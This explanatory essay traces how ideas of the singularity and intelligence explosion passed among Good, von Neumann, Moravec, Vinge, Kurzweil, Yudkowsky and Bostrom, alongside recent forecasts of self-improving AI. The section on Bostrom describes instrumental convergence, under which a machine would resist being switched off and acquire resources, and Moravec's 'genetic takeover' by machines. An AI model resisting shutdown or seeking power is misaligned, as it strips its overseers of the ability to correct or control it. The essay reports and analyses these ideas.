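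In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60 per cent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, and was aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028. Clark's forecast and OpenAI's target both come from parties with an interest in the technology looking close.

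Simulations using August estimates from Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster at the AI Futures Project, gave a median date of mid-2030 for superintelligence. In 51 per cent of them, improvements in research taste alone were enough to make each doubling of research speed come faster than the last. Replacing his estimate of how fast taste improves with the TasteVal trend raised that share to 88 per cent and moved the median date to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn called this a naive extrapolation and not a forecast, because it assumes that a trend less than a year old will continue and that models will get better at choosing problems as fast as they get better at choosing experiments.

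These forecasts are about different events, so they conflict less than the dates suggest. An AI system could build its successor by 2028, as Clark thinks likely, and that successor could build another. But if r is below 1, each generation would take longer than the one before.

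## How later writers joined these ideas, and who drew on whom

Vinge based his forecast on a trend in computer hardware that he took from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec had already combined that trend with the ideas of self-improving machines and self-reproducing machines. Ray Kurzweil, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom later combined the same ideas in other ways.

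### Moravec's estimate and the "genetic takeover"

Moravec estimated the brain's computing power by comparing the retina with computer programs that do similar work on images, then scaling the result up to the whole brain. His estimate was about ten trillion calculations a second, which he expected a supercomputer to reach by 2010 and a personal computer by 2030.

A later essay, *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, raises the estimate. At 50 billion instructions a second for each gram of nerve tissue, a 1,500-gram brain would perform 75 trillion, which the essay rounds up to 100 trillion. A personal computer of 1999 fell short of this by a factor of a million, or about twenty doublings. Computing power at a given price had doubled every two years before 1980, every 18 months in the 1980s and every year in the 1990s. Twenty doublings would take 40, 30 or 20 years at those respective rates, and the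 essay predicted that the gap would close in two or three decades.

An estimate like this gives a date for the hardware but not for the software. The fastest supercomputers passed ten trillion calculations a second in 2002 without showing any general intelligence. In a 2003 review, *MindChildren*, the blogger ^z asked where the fundamental progress in software was. Moravec had expected that progress to come from robots that have to cope with the physical world. Instead, programs trained largely on text learned to write, code and prove theorems, while robots still have difficulty handling objects.

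Moravec also expected machines to take over "their own maintenance, reproduction, and self-improvement", and called this a "new genetic takeover". The phrase comes from the chemist A. G. Cairns-Smith, who proposed that the earliest life consisted of clay crystals and that genes later displaced them. Moravec thought machines would displace genes in the same way, because human culture could then pass from one generation of machines to the next without people. The reproducing unit is therefore a whole culture with its factories and libraries, and no single machine has to contain a description of itself.

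Moravec's *After Life* (1989), an article adapted from the book, describes the human body as built from a "DNA tape" of about a billion bits, which blind evolution discovered over three billion years. It treats learning as a faster kind of evolution, and culture as faster still. Vinge made a similar analogy in 1993, in which machines outpace human thought as thought outpaced natural selection. But Moravec, like Good, doesn't specify how much each improvement helps with the next, which leaves a gap in his step from faster learning to "increasingly rapid self-improvement."

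Moravec knew that such machines would threaten human existence. In a passage that lukeprog quotes, he argued for building them anyway, because a deadly virus, an asteroid or the expanding sun would destroy a less capable culture sooner or later. That is a reason to want powerful technology eventually, but little reason to hurry, since most of those dangers are rare or remote.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

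In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil proposed a mechanism for accelerating technological progress. People use each generation of tools to design the next, so better tools speed up the design of their successors. If computing power is proportional to accumulated knowledge, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, both grow exponentially. He added that people invest more in a technology as it becomes more useful, which raises the growth rate. For example, if a quantity grows by 10 per cent a year now and that percentage doubles every twenty years, it will be growing by 20 per cent a year in twenty years and 40 per cent in forty.

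Any one kind of machinery eventually reaches its limits, but Kurzweil argued that another kind then takes over, as when computing moved from electromechanical devices to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits.

*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023), a history of AI safety, includes two of Kurzweil's predictions, that the 21st century would bring 20,000 years' worth of progress and that a singularity would occur in 2045. The first assumes that the rate of progress doubles every decade. If each decade is counted at the rate reached by its end, the ten decades contribute 20 + 40 + 80 and so on up to 10,240, for a total of 20,460 years of progress at the rate in 2000. Treating the growth as continuous gives about 14,800 years. Both calculations use a constant doubling time, so the rate of progress never becomes infinite. Kurzweil chose 2045 because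 he expected the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005, so the date depends on the multiple he chose.

Kurzweil's best-known chart runs from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. It plots how long ago each milestone happened against the time until the next one, with both scales marked in powers of ten. The points fall close to a straight line, and the gaps shrink from two billion years between the origin of life and cells to fourteen years between the personal computer and the web. Critics objected that he had picked the milestones and could have picked ones that fit. He replied with fifteen lists by other people and institutions, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, which showed the same trend.

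The reply answers the charge that he chose events to suit his theory, but it doesn't address a bias that all fifteen lists share, which is that people remember recent events in more detail than distant ones. Suppose a historian lists events from 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years ago. The gaps are 500, 250 and 125 years, and the chart shows a perfectly straight line. A historian in the year 1500 with the same habits of memory would have drawn the same line and found history accelerating towards 1500. The chart is therefore poor evidence of acceleration, though there is good evidence elsewhere.

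Kurzweil's charts of computing power per dollar don't have this problem, because they plot measurements. They are good evidence of exponential growth but weaker evidence that the growth rate itself is rising. The doubling time shortened until the 1990s, but Epoch AI estimated in 2022 that the performance of graphics chips per dollar had doubled only about every two and a half years since 2006. The computing power used to train leading AI systems has grown much faster. According to figures in Burden, it doubled about every two years from 1960 to 2010, then every 5.7 months until about 2015 and every 9.9 months after that. Much of this growth came from companies buying more chips, which fits Kurzweil's point about investment, but spending on chips can't grow faster than the economy forever.

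### Yudkowsky's three schools

By 2007 "the singularity" could mean Kurzweil's trend, Vinge's limit on prediction or Good's explosion. Yudkowsky, who had founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to build safe advanced AI, separated them in a post on the blog of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). He gave each school a modest "core" claim and a "strong" one:

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Main advocates |
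|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past understates future change | Progress follows smooth curves that allow fairly precise dates | Kurzweil |
| Event horizon | Minds greater than ours will make the future stranger than most science fiction | The future after them is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Intelligence that improves intelligence closes a feedback loop | The loop runs away until it reaches physical limits | Good, Yudkowsky |

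Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another while the strong ones tend to conflict. Vinge's strong claim is that nobody can predict what happens after superhuman AI arrives, so extending Moore's Law past that point to describe 2099 contradicts it. Doing so also assumes that superhuman designers would improve chips no faster than people did. The event horizon and the intelligence explosion conflict too, because the claim that a runaway will stop at physical limits is a prediction about what happens after superhuman minds appear.

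(Vinge had given up most of the strong claim in 1998, so the table describes his bolder statements better than his considered view.)

Yudkowsky compared the strong form of the explosion to nuclear fission. If each improvement triggers an average of 0.9 further improvements of similar size, the chain dies out after about ten improvements in total. If it triggers 1.1, the fiftieth round contains about 117. The comparison adds a numerical threshold that Good's argument lacked, corresponding to the condition that returns to research exceed 1. It doesn't give the speed of the explosion, which also depends on how long each round takes. Yudkowsky's later paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* again starts from Good's 1965 paper and is about how fast intelligence grows when it is reinvested.

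None of the three schools includes self-replication or von Neumann's claim that machines can build more complex machines. LessWrong's entry on the singularity still uses the same three schools. Yudkowsky credited Vinge with coining the word "singularity". Vinge did coin it in the sense of the creation of superhuman minds, but Ulam had already used the word in 1958 to mean a break in human history.

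### Bostrom's version

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom mostly avoided the word "singularity", which he thought had gathered too many meanings and too much utopian feeling. He kept the intelligence explosion and expressed its speed as a ratio:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort put into improving the system, weighted by the skill of whoever supplies it. Recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. Suppose the machine does all the improving, so that optimization power is proportional to its intelligence. Constant recalcitrance then gives exponential growth (e = 0 in the growth equation), while recalcitrance that halves whenever intelligence doubles gives a finite-time singularity (e = 1). Someone would have to measure the ratio of optimization power to recalcitrance, but Bostrom could only argue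 about its likely values.

Bostrom also offered a partial forecast where Vinge had seen a wall across the future. His "orthogonality thesis" holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so knowing that a machine is intelligent doesn't reveal its goals. But as Burden explains, the researcher Steve Omohundro had argued that machines with very different goals would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and improve their own abilities, and Bostrom developed this into "instrumental convergence", the idea that many goals are served by the same means. An observer might therefore predict that a machine will resist being switched off without knowing its goals or how it will resist. The forecast assumes that the machine pursues its goals consistently, which people often don't do.

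In Bostrom's book, self-replication is a way for a superintelligence to spread. He calculated that self-copying probes travelling at half the speed of light could reach about six billion billion stars before the expansion of the universe put the rest out of reach. In Moravec's account, reproduction helps to make machines independent of people, whereas Bostrom has the intelligence explosion come first and make it possible to build replicators.

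| | Moravec, 1988 | Kurzweil, 2005 | Yudkowsky, 2007 | Bostrom, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware trends | Main basis for dates | Main basis for dates | Part of one school | One factor among several |
| Accelerating progress | Culture evolves faster than genes | Central claim | A separate school | Background |
| Limits on prediction | Mentioned | Accepted in part | A separate school | Partly overcome |
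| Intelligence explosion | Follows once machines can improve themselves | Part of the general trend | A separate school, and his own | Central claim |
| Self-replication | Part of the takeover | Used in molecular manufacturing | Absent | A tool for spreading |

### What the references show

Good's 1958 lecture on perceptrons cites von Neumann's chapter in *Automata Studies*, a 1956 collection, in a remark about the brain. Good was discussing whether a thought depends on particular neurons or on large groups of them, and mentioned theories of how to get "reliability with unreliable components". In the same sentence he cited a paper by Shannon and Edward Moore, who had published his plan for self-replicating plants only two years earlier. Von Neumann and Moore had both designed self-replicating machines, but Good cited them for their work on reliability.

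Similar wording is a more promising sign that Good drew on von Neumann, but the publication dates weaken it. Good expected an "explosion" and wrote of a "critical size" for mechanical brains, and von Neumann had used "explosive" and "critical size" in his 1949 lecture at Illinois. The bibliography in Freitas and Merkle shows that this lecture was not printed until 1966, after all four of Good's versions. Von Neumann's 1948 lecture was in print from 1951, but it refers only to "a certain minimum level".

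Turing is a more likely source for "critical size". In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he compared most minds to "an atomic pile of less than critical size", in which an idea from outside sets off a few more before the effect dies away. He asked whether a machine could be made "super-critical", so that one idea would lead to a whole theory. Good had worked with Turing and had good reason to read the paper, but he may instead have picked up the phrase from newspapers, which often covered atomic physics.

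The 1965 paper cites three works on the intelligence explosion, all by Good. Its reference list has about 110 items, none by von Neumann or Turing. The list in the 1958 lecture also has nothing by Turing. Turing undoubtedly influenced Good, so the absence of a name from Good's references is weak evidence that the person did not influence him.

Vinge's 1993 sources include Ulam, Good, Drexler and Moravec but none of von Neumann's papers on automata. Two of his sources do discuss von Neumann's ideas about self-replication. Drexler's *Engines of Creation* opens its chapter on replicators by crediting von Neumann with outlining their principles in 1951, and a book by Tipler and the cosmologist John Barrow discusses von Neumann probes. Vinge's own argument didn't need self-replicating machines. He used Drexler for the limits of technology and for the argument about confinement, and Barrow and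 Tipler for how long life might survive in the universe.

Vinge's debt to Good may go back further than the paper suggests. In a note on his sources, Vinge asked for help finding Good's "Meta-Golden Rule", which tells people to treat their inferiors as they would like their superiors to treat them. He clearly remembered hearing of it in the 1960s. This shows that he knew at least one of Good's ideas about superior beings long before 1983, but not that he knew of the intelligence explosion that early.

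It is harder to tell whom Moravec drew on. In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978), he names von Neumann and Turing as scientists who had hoped that people would soon understand thinking well enough to duplicate it. He had said nearly the same in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976). The last chapter of *Mind Children* discusses Life, a cellular automaton that the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970, so the tradition of von Neumann's grid did reach Moravec, but as a way of thinking about simulated universes. The book's references may not show all his sources. John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, read the draft for the publisher and complained in his *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (1986) that the references were incomplete and that von Neumann's name was misspelled. According to ^z, Moravec acknowledged Vinge as a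 collaborator, so those two drew on each other.

Kurzweil cited von Neumann on both subjects. He used the misattributed quotation to introduce the singularity, and four chapters later he described the universal constructor and the machine in a sea of parts as forerunners of Drexler's assembler. He kept the two subjects separate and didn't argue that the self-copying machine had led to the idea of the singularity.

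| Text | What it cites or names | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann, 1948–49 | Turing's universal machine; McCulloch and Pitts | Strong: he explained what he took from each |
| Good, 1958 lecture | Von Neumann on unreliable parts | Strong that he knew the chapter; none that he used the self-copying machine |
| Good, 1965 | His own three earlier texts for the explosion | No documented debt to von Neumann |
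| Drexler, 1986 | Von Neumann on self-replication | Strong |
| Moravec, 1988 | Vinge as a collaborator; Cairns-Smith's idea of a takeover | Strong for both; weak for von Neumann's automata |
| Vinge, 1993 | Ulam, Good, Drexler, Moravec | Strong for Good and Moravec; he found Ulam's sentence afterwards |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Von Neumann on both subjects, Good, Vinge, Moravec | Strong, but with no link between von Neumann's two roles |
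| Yudkowsky, 2007 | Kurzweil, Vinge, Good | Strong; von Neumann is absent |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Good, Vinge, Kurzweil; von Neumann probes | Strong for Good; the probes are a separate topic |

### When von Neumann became a precursor

The timeline that Luke Muehlhauser posted as lukeprog on 31 March 2012 seems to be the first text to call von Neumann's passages on complexity a precursor of the intelligence explosion. Its entry for 1948–1949, headed "Precursor idea to intelligence explosion", quotes the passages on the minimum level of complexity and on "explosive" synthesis. The next entries on machine intelligence are Turing's 1951 talk and Good's lecture. If no one made the connection earlier, it came 63 years after the Illinois lectures and 46 years after their publication.

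The timeline shows that the "precursors" came before later ideas, but not that they led to them. lukeprog introduced the timeline by writing that such ideas usually grow and change as they pass "from mind to mind", which suggests influence. But when a commenter doubted that the history was worth the effort, he answered that it might help people judge how often others reach these conclusions independently. Judging that also requires evidence of who had read whom.

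*The Ignorance Explosion*, by Julius Lukasiewicz, is a good example of the difficulty. Lukasiewicz wrote in 1974 that a "merely intelligent man" was unlikely to be able to predict the impact of an ultraintelligent device. He had clearly read Good, because he repeated Good's opening sentence about the survival of man almost word for word. He also anticipated Vinge's main point by nearly a decade, but he is not among Vinge's sources, and Vinge says the problem came up while he was writing fiction.

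Later historians haven't all adopted lukeprog's reading. Burden also places von Neumann near the beginning of the field, but for a different reason. Burden's chapter credits him with first using the term "singularity", for a point at which progress becomes "incomprehensibly rapid", and credits Good with the intelligence explosion. Its section on early ideas leaves out the automata. Ulam's report doesn't support so firm an attribution to von Neumann, and it doesn't mention incomprehensible speed.

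### Influence, a common source, or hindsight

The case for direct influence is that Good could easily have known of the self-copying machine. *From Idea to Reality* notes that popular science magazines were covering it by the mid-1950s. But the machine he would have read about there only followed a description and did not write a better one. McCulloch had added learning to von Neumann's machine in 1952, but Good cited McCulloch only for his work on neurons. Good was also willing to cite von Neumann when he used his work. On the published record, direct influence is possible but unproven, though a letter or notebook could change that.

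A common source explains the similarities better than direct influence does. Von Neumann took the universal machine from Turing's 1936 paper, and Good learned about machine intelligence from Turing in person. Both men used the idealized neurons of McCulloch and Pitts. Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), told Good in conversation that McCulloch and Pitts had built on Wiener's unpublished work. Two mathematicians with this background, both writing soon after the atomic bomb, could be expected to speak of critical sizes and explosions without having read each other.

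The common source explains the vocabulary and the general idea of thinking machines, but not the loop in which machines design better machines. That idea had been in print since at least 1935, when John W. Campbell's story "The Machine" described a race that has its thinking machines build a better one, which then improves itself faster and faster. Good remarked in 1965 that people seldom made this point "outside of science fiction". He didn't name any stories, so nobody can say whether he got the idea from one or only recognized it there. Science fiction is still a more likely source than von Neumann's lectures, because it contained the actual argument and Good knew it did.

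Science fiction writers also continued to write about replicators. *More Recent Developments*, another chapter by Taylor and Dorin, lists 1960s stories by Poul Anderson, Stanislaw Lem, Fred Saberhagen and John Sladek about self-reproducing systems. Among researchers, von Neumann's work led mainly to further automata theory, and then to the engineers' factories, probes and assemblers. Vinge took up Good's argument and passed it on to Yudkowsky, who as a boy had read Vinge's remarks on the singularity in a story collection and decided to spend his life on the subject. Drexler and Moravec joined the two lines in the 1980s by writing about replicating machines and machine intelligence in the same books.

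The idea that the singularity descends directly from von Neumann's automata is therefore mostly a product of hindsight. Vinge had been writing about the singularity for about a decade when he looked for predecessors and found Ulam's sentence. That linked the idea to von Neumann, who was famous, and made it natural to look for signs of it in his other work. His passages on complexity do resemble Good's argument to a reader who already knows it. Good had von Neumann's chapter on unreliable parts available, but for that argument he listed only his own earlier writings.
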